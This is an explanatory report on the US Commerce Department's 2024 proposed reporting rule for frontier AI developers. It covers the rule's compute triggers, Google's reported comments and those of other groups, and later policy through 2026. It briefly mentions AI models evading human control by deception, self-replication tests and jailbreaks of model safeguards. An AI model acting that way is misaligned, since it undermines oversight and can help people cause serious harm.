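# Google's comments on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed reporting rule for frontier AI developers

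## What would the proposed rule have required of a company like Google?

On 11 September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest AI models, and owners of the largest computing clusters for training them, to report to the government every quarter. BIS published the text in the Federal Register (2024) and accepted public comments until 11 October. Google, which trains its Gemini models in its own data centers, reportedly asked for a narrower scope, less frequent reports and stronger confidentiality. The rule never took effect. In July 2026 the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still had no section 702.7, where BIS had planned to put the rule.

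### Where the proposal came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is better known for export controls, which govern what American technology may go abroad. Its Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security also studies industries that supply the military, mostly through questionnaires that companies must answer. Recent subjects include munitions suppliers and makers of chemicals used in medicines, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

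That office got its role in AI from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2(a) of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" would report on their training plans, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster would report its existence, location and total computing power.

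The order and the proposed rule both define a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

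Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute, for legal authority. Section 705 authorizes the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. This includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense, a term Congress has defined to include energy production, homeland security and space. Before seeking information, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already holds adequate data.

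The proposed rule was new in that BIS meant to keep collecting information indefinitely. Bullock (2024) pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the government had used section 705 mainly for one-off studies that ended in a written assessment, including one BIS did on AI in 1994. Some commenters thought indefinite collection was an improper use of the statute.

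Before proposing the rule, BIS had already sent a mandatory one-time survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had discussed the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days after the survey went out, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the DPA to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. The announcement did not mention a survey, and outside lawyers such as Mayer Brown (2024) could not work out what it had probably referred to until the proposed rule appeared.

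Companies answered the survey, telling Commerce about their red-team results (red-teaming is a structured search for flaws and dangerous capabilities), their plans to train powerful models and their computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). BIS did not name the survey's recipients in its notice. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

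A proposed rule is not yet binding. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes its draft, takes written comments from anyone, and must then consider them and respond to the significant ones in the final rule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). The agency has to address the substance of the comments, not just count those for and against, and it often groups its replies by concern, according to the Federal Register's *new submit a formal comment feature* (2014). This gives weight to a detailed filing from one of the few companies a rule would cover. Commenters on this rule could also mark parts of a filing as business confidential if they supplied a public version too, so a company's published comment may not include everything it told BIS.

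### The two triggers

BIS used the phrase "applicable activities" for the two things that would set off a report. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, that is, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. (A multiplication plus an addition, the basic step of neural network arithmetic, counts as two operations.)

The text covers "any AI model training run" of that size. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models, but the trigger is not limited to them. Read literally, it would have required a company to notify BIS of a very large run even if the model posed no serious risk, although most of the follow-up questions would have concerned dual-use models.

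The definition of training is also broad. It covers any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and BIS expressly included fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, with reinforcement learning from human feedback as its example. BIS did not say whether to count these stages separately or together. If a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total exceeds the reporting threshold but neither stage does. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS planned to cover those in a separate survey.

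The second trigger was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. A cluster counted if its machines were connected by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. BIS specified that peak "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds that chips can reach by skipping over zeros.

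Biden's order set interim thresholds for use until Commerce set its own. They used the same computing power as the proposed rule but a networking speed of only 100 gigabits per second, and they required all the machines to be in a single datacenter. BIS raised the speed, which would exclude some clusters, and dropped the single-datacenter condition, which could include others. BIS did not explain either change in the notice. For a company that links several facilities into one training system, dropping the single-datacenter condition might well matter more.

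The two triggers fit together, as a little arithmetic shows. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second needs

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to perform 10^26 operations. No real training run keeps its chips at their theoretical peak. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed 40% efficiency for a well-engineered run, which stretches the time to 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. (At the 46% that Google claimed for its PaLM 540B model, a figure Clark cites, it would be about 25 days.) So the smallest cluster that BIS wanted to hear about could train the smallest model that BIS wanted to hear about in roughly a month, and could do it three times between one quarterly notice and the next.

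Clark also assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision and costs $2 per hour to use. A cluster at the threshold would then hold about 50,000 chips, and the training run would cost about $69 million.

### One company, quarter by quarter

The proposed rule would have required "covered U.S. persons" to report, a group that includes any company organized under American law, such as Google, and its foreign branches. Suppose such a company decides in March to begin a training run of more than 10^26 operations in September.

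The company would first have to email BIS by 15 April, listing the applicable activities it plans up to 15 October. Further notices would be due by 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Because each notice covers six months and notices are due every three months, the July notice would list the September run again.

It is less clear whether the company would also have to report its activities from the quarter just ended. BIS wrote in its introduction that reports would cover that quarter as well as the following six months, and lawyers at the firm Skadden (Egan, Simon and colleagues, in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*) read the rule that way. But the rule's own paragraph on timing mentions only planned activities.

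After a company filed its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would send it questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit, and another 14 each time the new version was still incomplete. If BIS only wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for more. The existing survey regulations, as reproduced by BIS, already allow extensions for information requests in general, usually of no more than two weeks. A company that asks for an extension has to keep working to the original deadline until BIS agrees.

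BIS had to ask about four topics:

- ongoing or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cyber security around the training process;
- who owns and who possesses the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, with whatever the company has done to meet its safety objectives;
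- other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

The third topic is the most sensitive for a developer because it amounts to a list of the dangerous things its model can do. When BIS explained why it needed the results, it singled out tests of whether a model can make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

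The list was also open-ended, since questions had to address the four topics but "may not be limited to" them. None of the four mentions clusters, although Biden's order called for reporting their location and computing power, so BIS would presumably have relied on the open-ended wording to ask about them. Bullock joked that the rule required little beyond "an e-mail or two" every few months. That is a fair description of the notices but not of the questions, and later in the same essay he calls the information-gathering power "extremely broad and flexible".

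A company with no applicable activities left to report would still have had to email BIS to confirm this on each of the next seven quarterly dates. The seventh would fall 21 months after its last notice of applicable activities. After that, it would not have had to report again until it planned another large training run or cluster.

A company that refused to answer would face the ordinary consequences of ignoring a BIS survey. BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The court order and the prison term are more serious than the fine, which is negligible next to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

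BIS would treat the company's answers as confidential, as it does all survey responses. Officials may not publish or disclose them unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks that rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. Some commenters wanted stronger protections, mainly for how BIS would store the data.

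### What BIS wanted the data for, and the burden it expected

BIS justified the rule almost entirely on defense grounds, as section 705 largely required. It expected military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software to incorporate dual-use foundation models, so it argued that the government needed to know how many American companies were building them and whether to stimulate more development. It wanted test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an adversary might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on. It also wanted warning of what hostile states or terrorists might do with such models. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the proposal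 as an extension of the agency's long history of industrial surveys.

BIS estimated that the rule covered between zero and 15 companies at the time of publication, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, unless Commerce raised the thresholds.

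BIS estimated that the new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the work, but gave no breakdown. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks of one person's time. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Either amount is small for a company of Google's size, but the estimate is hard to check because the work depends mostly on how many questions BIS asks, and the rule set no limit on that.

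BIS invited comments on the whole proposed rule and said it was particularly interested in three matters: the quarterly schedule, including any alternative that would still get the information to the government in good time; how BIS should collect and store data it called "extremely sensitive"; and the technical thresholds for models and clusters. Google's reported requests, on frequency, confidentiality and scope, closely match these.

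## What did Google reportedly ask for, and how strong is the case for it?

It is unconfirmed that Google filed a comment on the rule at all. No news story or academic paper describing one has come to light, so the three requests attributed to the company have no known wording, and nobody can say how far Google wanted BIS to go on any of them. (Asking for two reports a year, for instance, is much more modest than asking for one.)

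The existing evidence is indirect. Bullock reviewed the published comments in October 2024 and described Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but did not name Google. He wrote that no leading lab had objected to mandatory reporting as such. That is consistent with the reported requests, which would have adjusted the rule without blocking it, but it is equally consistent with Google having filed nothing.

Google might also have commented through a trade association. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) filed comments, and in September 2026 CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* listed a Google representative, along with people from Amazon and Apple. The list does not show whether Google was a member in October 2024. Even if it was, it need not have agreed with everything CCIA filed.

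Other commenters did argue for all three changes, though, and their arguments can be judged without knowing what Google wrote.

### Scope

A narrower scope could mean that fewer activities trigger a report or that BIS asks fewer questions afterwards. The case for limiting the questions is stronger, because BIS had left the list open-ended.

According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group of nearly 400 companies, wanted BIS to request only records closely tied to the national defense concerns in its proposal. SIIA (2024) also warned that collecting too much information could make it less useful to BIS.

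Another comment shows that the worry about open-ended questions was reasonable. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, urged BIS to ask companies about their training data and their tests for bias, partly to inform policy on AI's effects on the economy and society. Those may be good questions, but they have little to do with whether American industry can supply the military. BIS could have tried to ask them under its open-ended wording, and a company would have had to refuse and argue about the statute's limits.

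Fixing the questions in advance also has a drawback. Bullock argued that the government still had to learn what information it needed and what that information meant, and would learn by collecting it. SIIA partly agreed. It expected the standard benchmarks to change and called the science of testing for dangerous capabilities immature, so it wanted BIS to refine its questions over time. It also wanted room for explanatory answers. Developers often put safeguards in the application around a model, for example, and a form covering only the model would miss them. This is in tension with OpenAI's wish for standardized information. The rule could probably have met most of both concerns by firmly limiting what BIS could use the answers for while letting the questions change.

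More precise requirements would not necessarily have been less burdensome. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, thought the proposal "thoughtfully limited in scope" but wanted one part made more specific. BIS had named the red-team results it cared about most, such as those on biological weapons and self-replication, only in its introduction. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) proposed moving that list into the binding text, limited to tests a company had run. METR also pointed out a drafting error. BIS asked about measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", but on a test of how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a higher score means the model is more dangerous.

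The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted much more. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked on its behalf for the raw data from red-team tests, the outliers, and anonymized profiles of the testers showing their expertise and conflicts of interest. The argument for outliers is strong because companies usually report averages, and a rare result may be the one that matters for a risk like a biological attack. But a company could show the range and distribution of its results without handing over all the data, and Chaudhry accepted that as a fallback. The institute also wanted a national registry of large collections of AI chips, with reports from chipmakers and data centers, which would have turned a survey of developers into a system for tracking hardware.

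In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, CCIA called the definition of training in the reporting triggers unclear and asked BIS to list activities that companies need not report. The definition's breadth is a smaller problem than BIS's failure to say how to count a model trained in several stages, since most fine-tuning uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. On counting, CCIA and SIIA more usefully suggested that BIS adopt the principles for measuring training compute proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

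Mozilla raised a similar problem with the word "planned", which could apply when a team first sketches a training run or only once someone approves the budget. A large developer may have many possible runs on its internal roadmap and carry out only a few. BIS did not say which it meant. Its Federal Register text includes a definition of "knowledge" borrowed from the export control rules, but the word does not appear in the reporting requirements.

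The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, raised the most basic objection to the triggers. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, it argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk because a model trained with a lot of it may be harmless, while a better-designed model trained with less may be dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance, and pointed out that draft guidance from another part of the Commerce Department already judged models by their capabilities.

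This is hard to dispute as a description of risk, but it does not work well as a trigger for advance notice, because a company can estimate the computing power of a run six months ahead but cannot measure the performance of a model that does not exist yet. BIS could have added a performance test for finished models, but that would have caught some that the compute threshold missed, so it would not obviously have helped a company that wanted a narrower rule. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported computing power as an interim threshold in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Mozilla wanted BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months, so that the rule did not gradually extend beyond frontier models to smaller developers as the technology advanced.

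Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, which may have no clear owner. Mozilla asked what an American programmer would have to report to BIS after contributing in their spare time to a project that later crossed the threshold. BIS should have answered that question, but the issue is minor for a company that trains models in its own data centers.

### Frequency

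The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, asked for annual reports. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted annual or semiannual reports, and Anthropic asked for semiannual ones, according to Bullock. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and Anthropic wanted more time too. The Center for AI Policy, however, supported the quarterly schedule.

Each notice to BIS covers the next six months, so quarterly notices overlap by three months. Semiannual notices would have ended the overlap but still covered the full year, while annual notices would have left BIS without coverage for half of it.

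| Schedule | Warning of a run planned long in advance | Longest wait for the next notice if a company decides on a run just after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 3 to 6 months | 3 months |
| Semiannual | 0 to 6 months | 6 months |
| Annual | 0 to 6 months for half the year, none for the other half | 12 months |

Although quarterly notices partly duplicate each other, their overlap can give BIS earlier warning of a training run. Suppose a company decides in March to start a run on 20 October. With quarterly notices, BIS learns of it in July. With notices only in April and October, the April notice covers plans only through 15 October, so BIS learns of the run from the October notice, five days before it starts. If BIS sends its questions the same day, the answers are due on 14 November under the proposed rule and on 14 December under CCIA's 60-day limit. The smallest reportable run on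 the smallest reportable cluster takes about 29 days, so it would end around 18 November, between the two deadlines.

In principle, a longer look-ahead would easily fix this. With a nine-month look-ahead, semiannual notices would still give BIS at least three months' warning of a run planned long in advance. Annual notices would need a 15-month look-ahead to give the same warning, and plans that far out are probably of little use. None of the three trade groups proposed a longer look-ahead, and without one the case for annual reporting is weak.

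Several commenters thought even quarterly notices were too slow. Chaudhry wanted companies to tell BIS within a week about dangerous capabilities that nobody had reasonably expected. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, proposed five days for major capability gains with imminent implications for national defense. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also argued for reports outside the schedule in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, agreed in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) and added that BIS should base the regular schedule on how long large training runs typically last.

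A company could discover a dangerous capability in testing the day after it files a notice, and a fixed schedule wouldn't require it to tell BIS until the next filing. A duty to report unexpected or major developments promptly would address this, but it would be hard to decide what qualifies, and a company that guessed wrong would be breaking a federal rule. Still, if BIS could rely on hearing urgent news within days, it would have less need for routine quarterly notices. A semiannual schedule with a longer look-ahead and a duty to report emergencies might well have served both sides better than the schedule BIS proposed.

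The industry groups objected mainly to the burden of reporting. All three said BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a survey of its members and listed the people a company would have to coordinate: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as the lawyers who support them.

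That makes it believable that 333 hours is too low, but none of the groups offered its own estimate. The Chamber also wrongly called 333 hours the "maximum" per company. It is the lowest average, because 15 was the highest number of companies BIS expected.

Even if the true figure were ten times as high and an hour of staff time cost $200, a year of reporting would cost about $670,000, or roughly 1% of the $69 million that Clark's assumptions give for the smallest reportable training run. The Center for AI Policy likewise called the compliance costs minimal next to the cost of developing large models. Reporting would also take time from other work, partly that of the few specialists who run a company's safety tests. SIIA was also concerned about start-ups, but few start-ups can pay for a training run of that size.

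Letting companies simply confirm that a previously reported cluster was still running would have been a smaller change than a new schedule, and it might have saved more work. All three trade groups asked whether companies would have to keep reporting such clusters, and CCIA suggested a confirmation instead. BIS seems to have intended something like this, since in its Federal Register introduction it promised "a simple notification" for companies with nothing new to report. BIS could have put that promise into the binding text with very little effort.

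### Confidentiality

The trade groups' main legal request concerned the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be.

This would probably have changed little, because the Defense Production Act already restricts disclosure of the answers, and FOIA has exemptions for records protected by another statute and for confidential business information. An explicit sentence would still have been worthwhile, because it would have spared companies some uncertainty without really burdening BIS.

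The security requests are more persuasive, because a ban on disclosure does not prevent theft. BIS would have held, in one place, information about the dangerous capabilities that several leading developers had found in their models and how they protected the weights. That collection would have been a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service than any single company's file.

CCIA asked BIS to publish its security protocols, collect only the data it needed, and provide something safer than email. SIIA explained that if a company emails an encrypted attachment and sends the password in a separate message, anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. It suggested a secure portal like the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs for software suppliers, and an isolated system for storage.

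The criticism slightly overstates what BIS had proposed. The rule required email for the quarterly notices, but BIS was to specify how to submit the detailed answers later, in its instructions to each company, so it could have set up a portal for them without changing the rule. Still, the notices would have revealed when a company planned its next big training run or cluster. BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential but did not describe its security measures.

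Groups that supported the rule also wanted better security. METR recommended strict access controls and end-to-end encryption, with a public key from BIS that companies could use to encrypt their messages. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. Better security is inexpensive, and both the companies that would file the reports and the groups that want the government to have them support it, so it is hard to see a good reason to refuse.

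Commenters disagreed over who else should see the information. IAPS wanted BIS to share safety-critical findings with other bodies, and perhaps to become a clearing house for them. Mozilla wanted BIS to pass on cyber threats and vulnerabilities to other AI companies and open-source developers. MIRI proposed tiers of confidentiality. If one company's tests revealed a flaw that other companies' models shared, a rule that kept every answer inside BIS would leave those companies exposed. OpenAI's proposed limit on use might have made such sharing harder. METR more modestly asked BIS to publish guidelines on what it may share inside and outside the agency, which is probably the right place to start.

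Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a misleading report. That is one reason to take seriously the proposal, made by the Future of Life Institute, IAPS and Palisade Research, to let employees report directly to BIS. Palisade also wanted BIS to interview employees from several teams at each company every quarter. An anonymous channel seems a fair exchange for stronger confidentiality, but quarterly interviews would have added considerably to the burden the companies were already complaining about.

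### Could BIS require the reports at all?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It called the Defense Production Act an emergency power and said AI was not an emergency that justified using it. It also objected to reporting with no end date, and argued that the rule would deter innovation and put proprietary information at risk.

Bullock notes that President George H. W. Bush raised this worry in 1992 when he signed a renewal of the act. Bush said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using section 705 to question AI companies would cause controversy, but also considered the authority strong.

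Bullock replies that the critics have a policy argument but not much of a legal one. Nothing in the act requires a survey to end or limits the act's use to increasing military production. Congress has defined national defense broadly, and presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies.

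Those examples involved other powers in the act, so they show that the act covers more than weapons factories, but not that section 705 allows a permanent reporting system. The text of section 705 is stronger support because it mentions regulations as well as studies. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but still urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have settled the question.

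Bullock thought any lawsuit would probably have to come from a company subject to the rule, and that none of the leading labs seemed inclined to sue. Google does not challenge BIS's authority in any of the three requests attributed to it.

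## What happened to the rule, and what has Google said about disclosure since?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a little over three months after BIS stopped taking comments on the proposed rule. The revocation was part of a longer order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter dated 17 March, *House Document 119-28* (2025).

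### A proposal left in limbo

In *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the law firm Steptoe named two main legal supports for the proposal. The revocation removed one of them. Only Congress can change the other, the Defense Production Act, so a later president could tell Commerce to collect the reports again as long as section 705 of the act remained in force.

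No final rule or withdrawal notice has come to light, so the proposal's formal status is unclear. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalized, but its entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), relies on a copy from November 2024, before the revocation. The absence of section 702.7 from the July 2026 eCFR is better evidence that BIS never finalized the rule.

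The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 doesn't mention the reporting rule. BIS's three main planned actions concern AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. BIS also planned changes to the regulations that cover its industry surveys, but the only one it singled out was about copper. The statement lists only the department's most important actions, so the omission doesn't prove that BIS had dropped the reporting rule.

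The AI export entry suggests why BIS might never withdraw the proposed reporting rule. BIS had already stopped enforcing the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, but still planned a new rule to rescind it formally because it remained in the regulations. An agency can abandon a proposed rule without formally withdrawing it.

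### Google's objection to disclosure in 2025

On 13 March, less than two months after the revocation, Google answered a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) sets out what the company wanted from the new administration's AI policy.

One of its recommendations was to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements". Google wanted the US government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's safeguards. It said governments were considering such rules, including in the EU, and argued that they did little good for the public.

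Google was mainly concerned here with information for a wide audience. As an alternative, it recommended model cards and technical reports, which developers already publish to tell customers and users about their models.

A confidential report to BIS would have given adversaries less access to test results than publication would. Suppose a company's testers find that a certain way of phrasing requests gets a model to help with a biological weapon. If the company has to publish that result, anyone can immediately try the phrasing. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have told BIS officials, who could go to prison for leaking it. Google's worry about adversaries would then apply only if someone stole the data or an official misused it. Google could consistently have opposed publication while accepting confidential reports, or it could have disliked both. Nothing it wrote in March 2025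 shows which view it held.

Google did not mention the reporting rule in its submission. The most likely explanation is that the rule no longer looked like a threat after Biden's order was revoked, though Google may never have minded it much. The submission did discuss BIS. Google complained that the diffusion framework put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, and promised a fuller analysis by 15 May. It also wanted the government to give BIS adequate resources and better tools.

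Google was blunter about state laws, asking the administration to support federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on frontier models. It called the matter "properly a federal prerogative". It preferred voluntary testing led by Commerce and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Google thought government testing was especially valuable where officials have expertise that companies lack, such as in nuclear weapons. It also wanted other countries to accept test results from a developer's home government, so that the developer would not have to repeat the tests in every market.

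### Washington turns to vetting models

Google got something close to that voluntary testing in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had partnerships with the center, renegotiated theirs.

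On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. Trump also specified that nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

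Access is better than a questionnaire for officials who want to know what a model can do, because they can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. But it comes much later. If a company decided in March to start a large training run in September, BIS would have heard about the run by 15 April. If the company planned to give the finished model to trusted partners on 1 December, the 2026 order would give officials access on 1 November at the earliest, six and a half months after the BIS notice. By then the model weights would exist and could already have been stolen.

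The 2026 trigger is also narrower in that it would not cover a model that could help a non-expert build a biological weapon but had unremarkable hacking skills. CAISI might still examine such a model under its agreement with the developer.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones at that scale. BIS partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

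In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

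The 2024 rule may not have prevented this. It would have given BIS red-team results, but Jeffrey Kessler, the agency's head, told a House committee that assessing models was CAISI's job. Still, the rule would have made public which developers had to report and the main topics BIS would ask about. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

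The episode also makes the June order look less voluntary. When another Democrat asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Google can decline to share a model under the order, but it now knows that BIS could respond by limiting the model's distribution.

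Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor named Google among the firms awaiting details at a White House meeting. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration does not plan to publish the text, so outsiders cannot check its thresholds or confidentiality terms. The BIS proposal, by contrast, was public, and commenters found drafting errors in it.

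### What states and the EU require

Google's binding duties come from other governments. California, through SB 53, and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A safety framework explains how a company evaluates catastrophic risks, and a system card describes a particular model's capabilities and risks.

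These documents cover some of what BIS wanted to know about tests and safety measures, but they are public. Companies know that competitors and attackers will read them, so they have good reason to leave out the most sensitive findings, which are the ones BIS most wanted. The documents are also a poor substitute for the advance notices, because a system card for a finished model doesn't cover planned training runs or new computing clusters.

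In the EU, there is some doubt about which incidents a developer must report. The AI Act's definition of a reportable incident fits AI systems, meaning products built on models, better than the models themselves. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* against relying on that wording alone, because EU courts also consider a law's context and objectives. It also cites the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts helped draft, as support. Incident reports would in any case give officials urgent information that BIS's fixed reporting schedule could have missed.

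### Google's own plan for a regulator

By June 2026 Google had proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The industry would fund this private body, and a federal agency, possibly Commerce, would oversee it. Google modeled it on bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposed organization's board would include independent directors and industry representatives.

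Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google wrote that computing power alone is a poor way to identify such models because it catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, but it accepted 10^26 operations as a first criterion. NIST or the new body would then promptly replace it with a standard based on capabilities such as facilitating cyberattacks or giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

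Each developer would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a materially new frontier model, attest that it had followed the framework. Independent auditors could check this once a year. They would audit procedure at first, and judge the models themselves only after the regulator had adopted technical standards.

| | BIS proposal, 2024 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Google's plan, June 2026 |
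|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary | Rules for all frontier developers |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations in training, or a large cluster | Advanced cyber capabilities | 10^26 operations at first, then dangerous capabilities |
| Timing | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before each major release, plus annual audits |
| What the company provides | Answers about training plans, weights, tests and risks | The model itself | An attestation and standard documents, plus early government access to some models |
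| Confidentiality | Statutory limits on disclosure | Protections in an unpublished framework | Confidential audit reports, public safety frameworks |

Google wanted three protections for companies in the audits. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings before the auditors finalized a report, and the final report would go to the regulator in confidence. The case for confidentiality is good, since an audit might describe weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. The limit on documents is harder to defend. Google's example of a suitable document is the model card, which companies already publish. If the list contained little else, an auditor would learn almost nothing new.

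Google also wrote that it had supported state legislation requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. This is slightly at odds with its request fifteen months earlier for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The two positions are compatible if Google sees the state laws as a stopgap, and it still wanted the federal government to lead on national security.

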